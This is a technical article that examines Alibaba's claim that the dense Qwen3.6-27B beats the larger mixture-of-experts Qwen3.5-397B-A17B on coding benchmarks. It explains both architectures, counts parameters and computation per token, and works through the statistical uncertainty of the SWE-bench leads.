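# Qwen3.6-27B against Qwen3.5-397B-A17B: judging a small dense model's lead over a large mixture-of-experts model on coding

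## The release and the claim

Qwen3.6-27B is a language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on April 22, 2026. It has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes), which anyone may download. Alibaba offered it mainly for programming and compared it with its earlier flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters from February 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.6-27B*, the new model surpasses the older one "across all major coding benchmarks", which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods.

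The post supports the claim with four pairs of scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair faults in real software projects, the 27B model solved 77.2 percent of the tasks and the 397B model solved 76.2 percent. The 27B model also led by 59.3 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and by 53.5 to 50.9 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. On SkillsBench, it led by 48.2 to 30.0. The leads range widely, from one point to about eighteen.

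The claim is remarkable because the new model is so much smaller. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) wrote of "big claims" in *Qwen3.6-27B* and compared the download sizes, which were 807 GB for the old flagship and 55.6 GB for the new model. Both come to about two bytes per parameter. Alibaba said in its post that the new model beats models with up to 15 times as many parameters, which is close to the actual ratio of 14.7 (397 billion to 27 billion).

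### The terms of the claim

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token by running the text so far through a series of calculations with its parameters. A dense model such as Qwen3.6-27B uses all its parameters for every token.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is a mixture-of-experts model, or MoE. Large parts of its network consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The "397B" in the name refers to the model's total parameters, the 397 billion it stores. The "A17B" refers to its active parameters, the 17 billion it uses for any one token, or about 4 percent of the total.

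The router in an MoE model chooses experts at each token, so a single programming task draws on a great many combinations of experts. Press accounts are often imprecise about this. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* describes MoE models as activating different sub-models "depending on the task". VentureBeat's *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17 beats its larger trillion-parameter model* correctly describes the 17 billion active parameters as "per token".

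Qwen3.6-27B has about a fifteenth as many total parameters as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so "small beats large" is a fair summary of what a user must store. It is a poor summary of the computation per token, because Qwen3.6-27B uses 27 billion parameters for each token and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses only 17 billion.

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text (and, for these models, images and video). Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training strongly affects programming skill, so two models of the same size and design can differ widely in it if one has had more or better post-training. In *Qwen3.5*, its announcement of the 397B model, Alibaba Cloud attributed the model's post-training gains over the older Qwen3 series mainly to a great expansion of reinforcement-learning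 tasks and environments.

Most of the benchmarks in the claim test the model as a coding agent, a language model that works on a software task over many steps by running commands, reading the output and editing files. To do this, the model needs a program called a scaffold or harness, which supplies the tools, passes back their results and sets limits on time and length. SWE-bench is usually scored by resolve rate, the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass after the agent's change. The resolve rate depends on both the model and the scaffold. Alibaba ran its SWE-bench tests in an in-house scaffold with a command shell and file-editing tools.

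Qwen3.6-27B is more exactly described as "open-weight" than as "open-source", Alibaba's term, because the company released the model's parameters (also called weights) and the configuration files needed to run them. The Qwen team licenses all its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution on light conditions, according to the Qwen3.6 project's README file (Qwen, 2026). NVIDIA later published a quantized version, which stores the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, under the same licence (NVIDIA, *Qwen3.6-27B-NVFP4*, 2026).

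### The order of the releases

Qwen is both Alibaba's family of models and the team that builds them. Qwen's GitHub log dates the first Qwen3.5 release, the 397B model, to February 16, 2026. Three smaller models followed on February 24, including the dense Qwen3.5-27B, and four even smaller ones on March 2. Qwen3.5-27B is the same size as Qwen3.6-27B, so readers can use the pair to compare the two generations.

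Alibaba's claim for its February flagship, the 397B model, was much like its claim in April. VentureBeat reported the February release as a win over Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. In the February table, the 397B model scored 76.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 75.3 and 22.5 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the version of Qwen3-Max that reasons at length before it answers. So twice in little over two months, Alibaba announced that a smaller new model had overtaken a larger old one, by about a point on SWE-bench Verified and by much more on Terminal-Bench. The February winner was a mixture-of-experts model, so a newer model can overtake a bigger predecessor without being dense, which is a reason for caution before crediting the April result to the dense design.

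Alibaba Cloud announced the first model of the next generation, Qwen3.6-Plus, on April 2 in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026). It is a closed model that customers use over the internet on Alibaba's servers. The accompanying post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*, calls it a "hosted model" and promises smaller open models "in the coming days". The first of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. It was released on April 16, and Alibaba Cloud said in its release post that it rivalled much larger dense models. The second, Qwen3.6-27B, followed on April 22.

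Alibaba compares its new 27B model with a flagship it calls "previous-generation", and the two differ in size, design and training. A large mixture-of-experts model with Qwen3.6 training would have made a cleaner comparison, but the log shows no open Qwen3.6 model close to 397 billion parameters.

Qwen3.6-27B accepts text, images and video as input. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million with an added technique. By default the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alibaba also trained the Qwen3.6 models to use reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, an option it recommends for agents, whose work can run to hundreds of turns.

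Alibaba has since released newer open models. Qwen3.8-27B came out in August, also under Apache 2.0 according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). On December 4, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

### What the model card contains

The claim can be checked against the model card, the technical description that Alibaba published with the weights. QXA's *Qwen3.6-27B* reproduces the card in full on Hugging Face, where most people download open models. The card has ten rows of scores under "Coding Agent", and the 27B model leads the 397B model in all ten.

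| Row in the model card | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2 | 77.2 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.9 | 53.5 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.3 | 71.3 | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 6.8 |
| SkillsBench | 30.0 | 48.2 | 18.2 |
| QwenWebBench (a rating) | 1186 | 1487 | 301 |
| NL2Repo | 32.2 | 36.2 | 4.0 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 70.7 | 72.4 | 1.7 |
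| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 48.1 | 60.6 | 12.5 |
| QwenClawBench | 51.8 | 53.4 | 1.6 |

The ten rows amount to fewer than ten independent tests. Two come from Claw-Eval, three belong to the SWE-bench family, and two, QwenWebBench and QwenClawBench, are Alibaba's own. QwenWebBench also uses a chess-style rating, so the 301-point lead on it can't be compared with the other leads. Still, the claim as worded matches the table. It also holds for LiveCodeBench, a test of short programming problems that the card lists under reasoning. The 27B model scores 83.9 on that test, and the larger model scores 83.6.

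Outside coding, the 397B model mostly leads. It scores higher on all four knowledge tests (70.4 to 66.0 on SuperGPQA, for example) and on six of the eight tests under "STEM & Reasoning". It also leads by 67.1 to 56.1 on SimpleVQA, which asks factual questions about pictures. Alibaba claimed only that the 27B model leads in coding, and its table does not support a broader claim, such as that the 27B model has replaced the 397B model.

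Secondhand reports are less reliable than the model card. The Decoder copied the two best-known score pairs correctly but wrote that the model wins on "nearly every" coding benchmark, which understates the table's results. GMT8 Press' *Ali Tungyi Laboratory open sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model* (2026) gave that model 350 billion total and 30 billion active parameters, ten times the correct figures. The card is also easy to misread, because it has six columns of models and the one next to Qwen3.6-27B belongs to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scores 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified and 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both scores are lower than the 397B model's, so copying them by mistake would reverse the claim.

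Alibaba's documents are also inconsistent in some details. Alibaba introduces Qwen3.6-27B on the model card as the first open-weight Qwen3.6 model, but lists the 35B-A3B six days earlier in the release log. It also gave the 397B model's SWE-bench Verified score as 76.4 in February and 76.2 in April. The 0.2-point difference is small, but it is a fifth of the lead in question.

### What a judge of the claim has to settle

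The size comparison needs explaining before the scores. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stores about fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B but uses fewer per token (17 billion against 27 billion). Interpreting these figures requires knowing how each model computes a token and what the idle experts contribute.

The one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified may be no more than the difference between two runs of the same model. The SWE-bench Pro result is also open to doubt because Alibaba corrected some of the tasks before testing. The leads on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SkillsBench are too large to dismiss as variation between runs, but the test conditions, such as the scaffold, the time limit and the choice of tasks, may have favoured one model.

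Alibaba produced the Qwen scores in the table. Results from outside testers, who have no stake in the outcome and use other scaffolds, would add more to the case than another result from Alibaba. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Qwen3.6-27B ties with it at 59.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but trails it 77.2 to 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, so how close the two models are depends on which benchmarks one trusts.

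Alibaba's post concludes that "a well-trained dense model can surpass much larger predecessors", which suggests two explanations for the lead, the training and the dense design. Other Qwen models help to separate them. Qwen3.5-27B is the same size as Qwen3.6-27B but has older training, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the newer training and a mixture-of-experts design. Controlled studies that train both kinds of model under matched conditions give more direct evidence about the effect of the design than any pair of commercial releases can.

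For someone choosing between the models, the reason for the smaller one's lead matters less than the cost of running each. Qwen3.6-27B, at 55.6 GB, fits on far more machines than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 807 GB. But the larger model uses fewer parameters per token, which can be an advantage on a server with enough memory to hold it. The better choice depends on the available hardware, the number of users and the kind of code they write. No published benchmark can replace a trial on one's own coding tasks.

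## How the dense and the mixture-of-experts model compute each token

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B share most of the steps for processing a token. Each model first looks up the token in a table with 248,320 rows, one for each vocabulary entry. The row is a vector, a list of 5,120 numbers in the 27B model and 4,096 in the 397B model. The vector passes through a stack of layers (64 in the 27B model, 60 in the 397B model), and a final matrix converts the result into a score for every vocabulary entry. The program running the model draws the next token mostly from the high-scoring entries and repeats the process with that token.

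Every layer has two parts. A token mixer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each part's output to the vector. Qiita's *Qwen3.5のモデル構造からMoEを理解する*, a Japanese walk-through of the Qwen3.5 source code, follows a token through these steps in the mixture-of-experts models. The dense model differs only in the feed-forward network.

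### The shared part: two kinds of attention

The layers in both models come in groups of four. The first three layers of each group use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the fourth uses gated full attention. The 27B model has 16 such groups, according to the copy of its card on Hugging Face, and the 397B model has 15, according to the card from Qwen.

Full attention is the standard method. For each token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values, with more weight on the closer matches:

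output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, K and V hold all the keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The program keeps old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. Both the cache and the work of searching it grow with every token.

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced Gated DeltaNet in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). It replaces the growing cache with a matrix S of fixed size, which acts as a lookup memory: multiplying S by a key returns the value stored under that key. For each token the layer updates the matrix and then reads it with the query. With its terms regrouped, the update is:

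S′ = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ, and the output is S′q

The number α, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the memory, so a value near 0 wipes it. The product αSk is what the shrunken memory returns for the key k, and v − αSk is the new value minus that result. The layer adds this difference to the memory under the same key, scaled by β, which is also between 0 and 1. It computes α and β from each token, so the model learns in training when to forget and when to overwrite.

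Suppose a program sets a timeout to 30 seconds and later changes it to 60. A simpler linear-attention layer, which only adds new values to old ones, would return 90. With α and β both at 1, Gated DeltaNet adds the difference of 30 to the stored 30 and returns 60. Real keys and values are vectors of 128 numbers, and the keys overlap, so the replacement is rarely exact. Gated DeltaNet also uses a single number, β, to control both erasing and writing. A later design, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), controls them separately.

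A fixed-size memory can hold only so many keys before they interfere. Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding a long random identifier in a text and asking for it back. Gated DeltaNet retrieved it 86.6 percent of the time from texts of about 1,000 tokens and 27.6 percent of the time from texts of about 4,000. On six more realistic retrieval tasks, it averaged 30.6, against 37.0 for a model with ordinary attention and 39.0 for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention over a window of recent tokens. A coding model would probably do badly with Gated DeltaNet alone, because exact recall matters a great deal in programming, where one wrong character in a name can break the code.

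Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the post on the architecture that Qwen3.5 builds on, reported that using three DeltaNet layers for every attention layer consistently beat using either kind alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the practical lessons of post-training, explains that a one-to-one ratio uses too much memory for the cache, while a seven-to-one ratio loses recall. It also reports that removing the DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. These figures are a poor guide to the relative value of a layer because there are three times as many DeltaNet layers to remove, but the model clearly needs both kinds.

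Gated attention adds a last step, in which the layer multiplies each number in the attention output by a factor between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the best variant lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.8 to 60.8. In a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 34.2 to 37.8 percent, or by six problems. The gate also largely corrected a common fault, in which models attend heavily to the first token of the text, whatever it is. The share of attention on that token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

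The gate helped both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B both have it, along with the DeltaNet layers and the three-to-one ratio, so none of these features can explain why the smaller model scores higher.

### Why the cache stays small

Only the full-attention layers need a KV cache, so a model with this layout stores a quarter of what it would with full attention in every layer. The 27B model has 16 full-attention layers, each with four key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 256 numbers. That comes to 2 × 4 × 256 × 16, or 32,768 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a full context window of 262,144 tokens takes about 17 GB. With full attention in all 64 layers, it would take about 69 GB, more than the model's parameters take.

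The DeltaNet layers add a fixed amount of memory, regardless of context length. In the 27B model, each one stores 48 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, as much as one attention layer caches for 384 tokens. At the full context window, an attention layer's cache is almost 700 times that size.

The 397B model has the smaller cache because its attention layers have only two key-value heads each. A user in a Hugging Face discussion put this cache at 15 kB per token with one byte per number, correcting a memory calculator that had treated all 60 layers as full attention. The 27B model needs about 33 kB on the same basis.

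The saving should matter more as the text gets longer, and Alibaba Cloud's speed figures fit that. The company reported that the 397B model generates text 3.5 times as fast as the older Qwen3-235B-A22B at a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000. The models differ in other ways, including the number of active parameters, but that number does not change with context length, so it can't explain why the gap grows.

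### The feed-forward network: one block or 512 experts

After the token mixer, the vector enters the feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters in both models. In the 27B model this is a single block of width 17,408, and every token passes through all of it. The block multiplies the vector by two matrices, each of which produces 17,408 numbers. It puts one of the two results through a smooth curve called SiLU, multiplies the two together number by number, and uses a third matrix to bring the product back to 5,120 numbers:

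F(x) = W₃(SiLU(W₁x) × W₂x)

In the 397B model, each layer has 512 routed experts and one shared expert. An expert has the same form as the block in the 27B model but a width of only 1,024. Each token uses ten of the routed experts and the shared one. The router that selects the ten is a single matrix R, with one row per expert, and the calculation has three steps:

p = softmax(Rx)

gᵢ = pᵢ / (the sum of p over the ten highest-scoring experts)

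y = the sum of gᵢFᵢ(x) over those ten, plus σ(s·x)F₀(x)

The router gives each of the 512 experts a share p, and the shares add up to one. The model keeps the ten experts with the largest shares and rescales those shares to add up to one. If the ten shares total 20 percent and one expert's share is 4 percent, that expert's weight becomes 0.2. The output y is the weighted sum of the ten experts' results plus the result of the shared expert F₀, which has its own weight. The model computes this weight by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a learned vector s, then applying σ, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

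The formula draws on code from three Qwen generations. A Chinese commentary on the older Qwen3 code, *门控MLP(Qwen3MLP)与稀疏混合专家(Qwen3MoeSparseMoeBlock)模块解析*, shows the softmax, the selection and an optional rescaling. The settings for Qwen3-Next in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* turn the rescaling on. The Qwen3.5 code in the Qiita article adds the weighted shared expert.

A router could also send most tokens to a few experts, and the others would then learn little. The Qwen3.5 code can add a small penalty for uneven routing during training, which Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 Moe* calls an "auxiliary load balancing loss".

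Each layer uses only ten of its 512 routed experts for any one token, leaving 502 idle. The idle experts are useful for other tokens, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten from 512 in each of the 60 layers. With Qwen3-Next, Alibaba Cloud found that adding experts while keeping the number in use fixed steadily lowered the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. The idle experts therefore improve the model, and the count of 17 billion active parameters understates what it has learned, although it cannot apply all 397 billion parameters to any one token. Measuring how much an idle parameter is worth compared with an active one would require controlled studies of scaling.

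### Counting the parameters

The model cards give enough detail to check the totals in the models' names. Each of the 27B model's 64 layers has a feed-forward block made of three 5,120 by 17,408 matrices. That is about 267 million parameters per layer, or 17.1 billion across all 64.

The table that converts tokens to vectors has 248,320 × 5,120 entries, or 1.27 billion, and the output matrix is the same size. Some models use one matrix for both, and Qwen's card for a much smaller Qwen3.5 model marks the two as tied. The 27B card doesn't, so both matrices count, for a total of 2.54 billion parameters.

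The token mixers make up the rest. A full-attention layer in the 27B model has 24 query heads of 256 numbers each, so its query matrix has 5,120 × 6,144 entries, about 31.5 million. The output matrix is the same size, and so is the gate matrix if the gate acts on each number separately, as in the best variant that Qiu and colleagues tested. The key and value matrices add 10.5 million, which brings the total to about 105 million per layer and 1.7 billion over 16 layers. A similar count gives about 116 million for a DeltaNet layer and 5.6 billion for all 48.

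The table repeats the calculation for the 397B model, in billions of parameters.

| Part | 27B: stored and used | 397B: stored | 397B: used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks, with routers | 17.1 | 387.4 | 8.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Full-attention layers | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Token table and output matrix | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 26.9 | 396.3 | 17.3 |

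The totals are within about 2 percent of the parameter counts in the models' names. They leave out the part that handles images and a small module for predicting several tokens ahead, which probably explains why Qwen3.6-27B's 55.6 GB download works out to nearly 28 billion parameters at two bytes each.

Excluding their feed-forward networks, the two models are almost the same size, with 9.8 billion parameters in the 27B model and 8.9 billion in the 397B model. The experts hold about 98 percent of the 397B model's parameters and account for nearly all of the difference in storage. But each token passes through only eleven experts. Their combined width of 11,264 is smaller than the 27B model's feed-forward width, and the token's vector is also narrower, so the 397B model does half as much feed-forward computation per token.

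### Arithmetic per token

Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The 27B model therefore performs about 54 billion operations for a token, and the 397B model about 34 billion. The "small" model does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the large one, while the large one stores about 15 times as many parameters. (Looking a token up in the table takes no multiplication, which lowers both estimates slightly but barely changes the ratio.)

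The 27B model's lead in coding is therefore less surprising than it seems from the download sizes, although its newer training may matter more than its extra computation per token.

The estimate leaves out attention over the KV cache, which takes substantial computation in long coding sessions. For every earlier token, each query head compares one key and adds in one value, which takes about 1,024 operations. The 27B model has 24 query heads in each of 16 full-attention layers, for about 0.39 million operations per earlier token. The 397B model has 32 query heads in each of 15 layers, for about 0.49 million. Adding the attention operations to the first estimate gives the following totals, in billions of operations per new token.

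| Tokens already in the context | 27B | 397B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 54 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 74 | 59 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 83 | 1.1 |
| 200,000 | 133 | 132 | 1.0 |

The difference in computation per token between the two models shrinks as the text grows and disappears at around 200,000 tokens, the context limit Alibaba set for its SWE-bench tests. An agent starts with a short context and fills it as it reads files and command output, so over a whole task the dense model does between 1 and 1.6 times as much computation per token as the mixture-of-experts model. The DeltaNet layers hardly affect this ratio, because updating and reading their matrices takes less than half a billion operations per token in either model, however long the text.

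The estimate also leaves out the number of tokens each model processes. A model that reasons longer before answering uses more computation for the same task. At short contexts, the 397B model would have to process about 1.6 times as many tokens as the 27B model to use as much arithmetic. Alibaba's score tables don't show how many tokens either model used, so the total computation behind each score is unknown.

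Counting operations also says little about speed, which often depends more on how fast the hardware can read the parameters from memory.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Both models can use speculative decoding to produce more than one token per pass. Each has a small module for multi-token prediction, which guesses the next few tokens with little compute. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and continues from there. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, supported this method for Qwen3-Next. Alibaba's model cards recommend the same settings for both models, with two guesses at a time in vLLM.

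Alibaba Cloud said that Qwen3-Next's main model accepts a high proportion of the tokens guessed by its multi-token prediction module. The company trained the module to guess several steps ahead, as it must in use, and reported that multi-token prediction also improved the model's overall performance.

Speculative decoding can save time, but it doesn't reduce computation, since the main model still does the full calculation for every token it accepts and the work on rejected guesses is wasted. Even the time saving is disputed. *What Broke & Why* reports that speculative decoding "falls flat" on Qwen3.5 and attributes this to the mix of layers. The DeltaNet memory is a likely reason. A program can delete a rejected token from a KV cache, but a DeltaNet matrix blends all the tokens it has received. *TokenGate* (2026), which describes a way to drop unneeded tokens from long inputs, notes that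 the matrix "cannot be pruned per token". After a rejected guess, the program therefore has to restore an earlier copy of the matrix or recompute it. With the 397B model, the program may also have to read more parameters from memory to check several guesses at once, because each guessed token may need different experts.

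## Checking the SWE-bench scores

Qwen3.6-27B leads Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by small margins on the three SWE-bench tests, scoring 77.2 percent to 76.2 on Verified, 53.5 to 50.9 on Pro and 71.3 to 69.3 on Multilingual. How much these margins mean depends on the number of tasks in each test, how much a score varies when the same model repeats the test, and whether the tasks are sound.

### How a task is built and scored

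A SWE-bench task starts from a real repair to a software project. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original benchmark, released in 2023, uses resolved issues (fault reports or change requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. It pairs each issue with its pull request, the code and tests with which a developer resolved it. The model receives the issue's text and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the repair, and must then write its own change to the code.

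Two groups of tests decide the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the developer's fix, so a failure there means the model's change broke something else. The model is not shown either group, and it gets credit only if every test passes, with no partial credit for a nearly complete repair.

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of the original SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from the history of feature changes in public and private repositories. Its public part contains 731 tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual, as SemiAnalysis explains, extends the same exercise to repositories in languages other than Python, and has 300 tasks. In numbers of tasks, the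 27B model leads the 397B model by 386 to 381 on Verified, about 391 to 372 on Pro, and 214 to 208 on Multilingual.

### Alibaba's test conditions

According to a footnote in Alibaba Cloud's release post, the SWE-bench tests used the company's in-house scaffold, a temperature of 1.0, a context window of 200,000 tokens, and a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro.

The choice of scaffold matters most when comparing SWE-bench scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, with ten runs of each setup. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5 percent in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and 34.9 percent in a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained in R2E-Gym, averaged 31.4 percent in nano-agent and 34.4 percent in R2E-Gym.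 Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym.

Giving both models the same scaffold, as Alibaba did, doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison. If Alibaba used its internal scaffold more in training Qwen3.6 than in training Qwen3.5, the newer model would have an advantage that users of other scaffolds might not see. Alibaba hasn't released the scaffold, so outsiders can't check for this advantage or expect to reproduce the 77.2 score with a different scaffold.

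Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Alibaba also set top_p to 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The effect of temperature varies by model. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent in nano-agent at 1.0 and 20.4 percent at 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and at 0. The model card on Hugging Face recommends 0.6 for "precise coding tasks", so a tester who follows it will run Qwen3.6-27B at a different temperature from the one Alibaba used.

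A 200,000-token window lets an agent work through long sessions. A home computer may only have memory for a much smaller window, and the scaffold must then drop or summarize earlier steps, or end the run, when a session outgrows it. That alone may lower scores on the longest tasks. Alibaba advises a window of at least 128,000 tokens.

Alibaba fixed "some problematic tasks" in the public set of SWE-bench Pro and tested all the baselines on the corrected version, so the comparison within its table is fair. But the footnote doesn't list the corrected tasks or give their number. The score of 53.5 therefore can't be compared with scores on the original version, where models may score lower because some of the tasks are faulty.

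*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, a simple public scaffold. The model resolved 44 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, well below Alibaba's figure of 53.5 percent. However, the study limited the model's reasoning to 16,384 tokens per step and used only tasks on which all four models it tested had finished normally and submitted a change. With only 100 tasks, the score also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the result neither confirms nor refutes Alibaba's figure.

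### The standard error of a lead

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a test with pass-or-fail tasks, where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks:

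SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, p is 0.772 and n is 500, so the standard error is 1.88 percentage points. For the 397B model it is 1.90. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is:

SE(difference) = √(1.88² + 1.90²) ≈ 2.67 points

The one-point lead is therefore about 0.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 70 percent of the time. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously at 1.96 standard errors, which chance exceeds 5 percent of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes evidence at one standard error as "very weak", since chance exceeds it 32 percent of the time.

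The table below shows the same calculation for all three benchmarks. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference, in points. Negative numbers mean the 397B model leads.

| Benchmark | Lead (points) | Lead (tasks) | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1.0 | 5 | 2.7 | 0.4 | −4.2 to 6.2 |
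| Pro | 2.6 | 19 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.5 to 7.7 |
| Multilingual | 2.0 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.5 | −5.3 to 9.3 |

(The Pro row assumes that Alibaba's corrections left the number of tasks at 731.)

The 27B model leads on all three benchmarks, but together the results are only weak evidence that it is better. Its combined lead is 30 tasks out of 1,531, or about 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

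The ranges also make it unlikely that the 27B model is more than about four points worse than the 397B model on tasks like those in Verified, run in Alibaba's scaffold. Coming that close with a fifteenth of the parameters is already an achievement, and the SWE-bench data support that claim much better than they support the word "surpassing".

### Pairing the results task by task

The calculation so far treats the two models as if each had faced its own set of tasks. In fact they faced the same ones, and a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by comparing the models on each task. Miller's formula for it subtracts a term that grows with r, the correlation between the two models' results:

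SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the two models' per-task results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead on Verified would fall from 2.67 to 1.89 points, and the lead would equal 0.5 standard errors instead of 0.4.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, only the split tasks, which one model solved and the other failed, help show which model is better. Suppose the 27B model alone solved 25 tasks and the 397B model alone solved 20. The 27B model leads by five tasks, and the standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of split tasks, √45 or 6.7 tasks, which is 1.3 points. With fewer split tasks, the standard error would be smaller and a five-task lead would be stronger evidence.

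Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs suggest how many split tasks to expect. In five attempts at each task, Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 76.2 percent of the tasks at least once and 49.1 percent all five times, which leaves 27.1 percent, about 135 tasks, with mixed results. If a task's five attempts split four to one, two attempts picked at random will disagree 40 percent of the time, and if they split three to two, 60 percent of the time. Two single runs of the same model would therefore disagree on roughly 54 to 81 of the 500 tasks. The Qwen models score higher than Devstral-2 and may be more consistent, but the differences between them are an added source of disagreement. With 65 split tasks, the lead on Verified would be about 0.6 standard errors.

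If Alibaba ran each model once, the lead on Verified can't be statistically significant, whatever the results on individual tasks. The best possible case for the 27B model is that it solved every task the 397B model solved and five more. If the models were equal and each task that only one model solved was a coin toss between them, all five would go to the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20.

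On SWE-bench Pro, a lead of 19 tasks would pass the significance threshold if there were fewer than about 94 tasks out of 731, or 13 percent, that one model solved and the other didn't. That share is near the low end of what repeated runs of Devstral-2 would suggest, so it is possible but not likely.

The paired analysis needs results for each task, but Alibaba's table gives only the totals. Those results would also show how the gains and losses are spread across tasks. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the same average difference can come from small gains across most tasks or from two systems solving different subsets. A user who switched from the 397B model to the 27B model would barely notice the change in the first case, but in the second, some kinds of work that used to succeed would fail.

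### Running the same model twice

Some of the uncertainty comes from the models. A model that draws its tokens at random may choose a different command early in a task and end up with a different repair. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Across their 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly repeatable. For instance, rounding can depend on which other requests the computer is processing.

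*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports similar variation with newer agents. Its standard deviations, from only three runs per setup, range from 0.87 points on a 200-task subset of Verified to 4.00 points on a 100-task subset of Pro. Scores vary more on small subsets than on full benchmarks, so at full size these two figures would be about 0.6 and 1.5 points.

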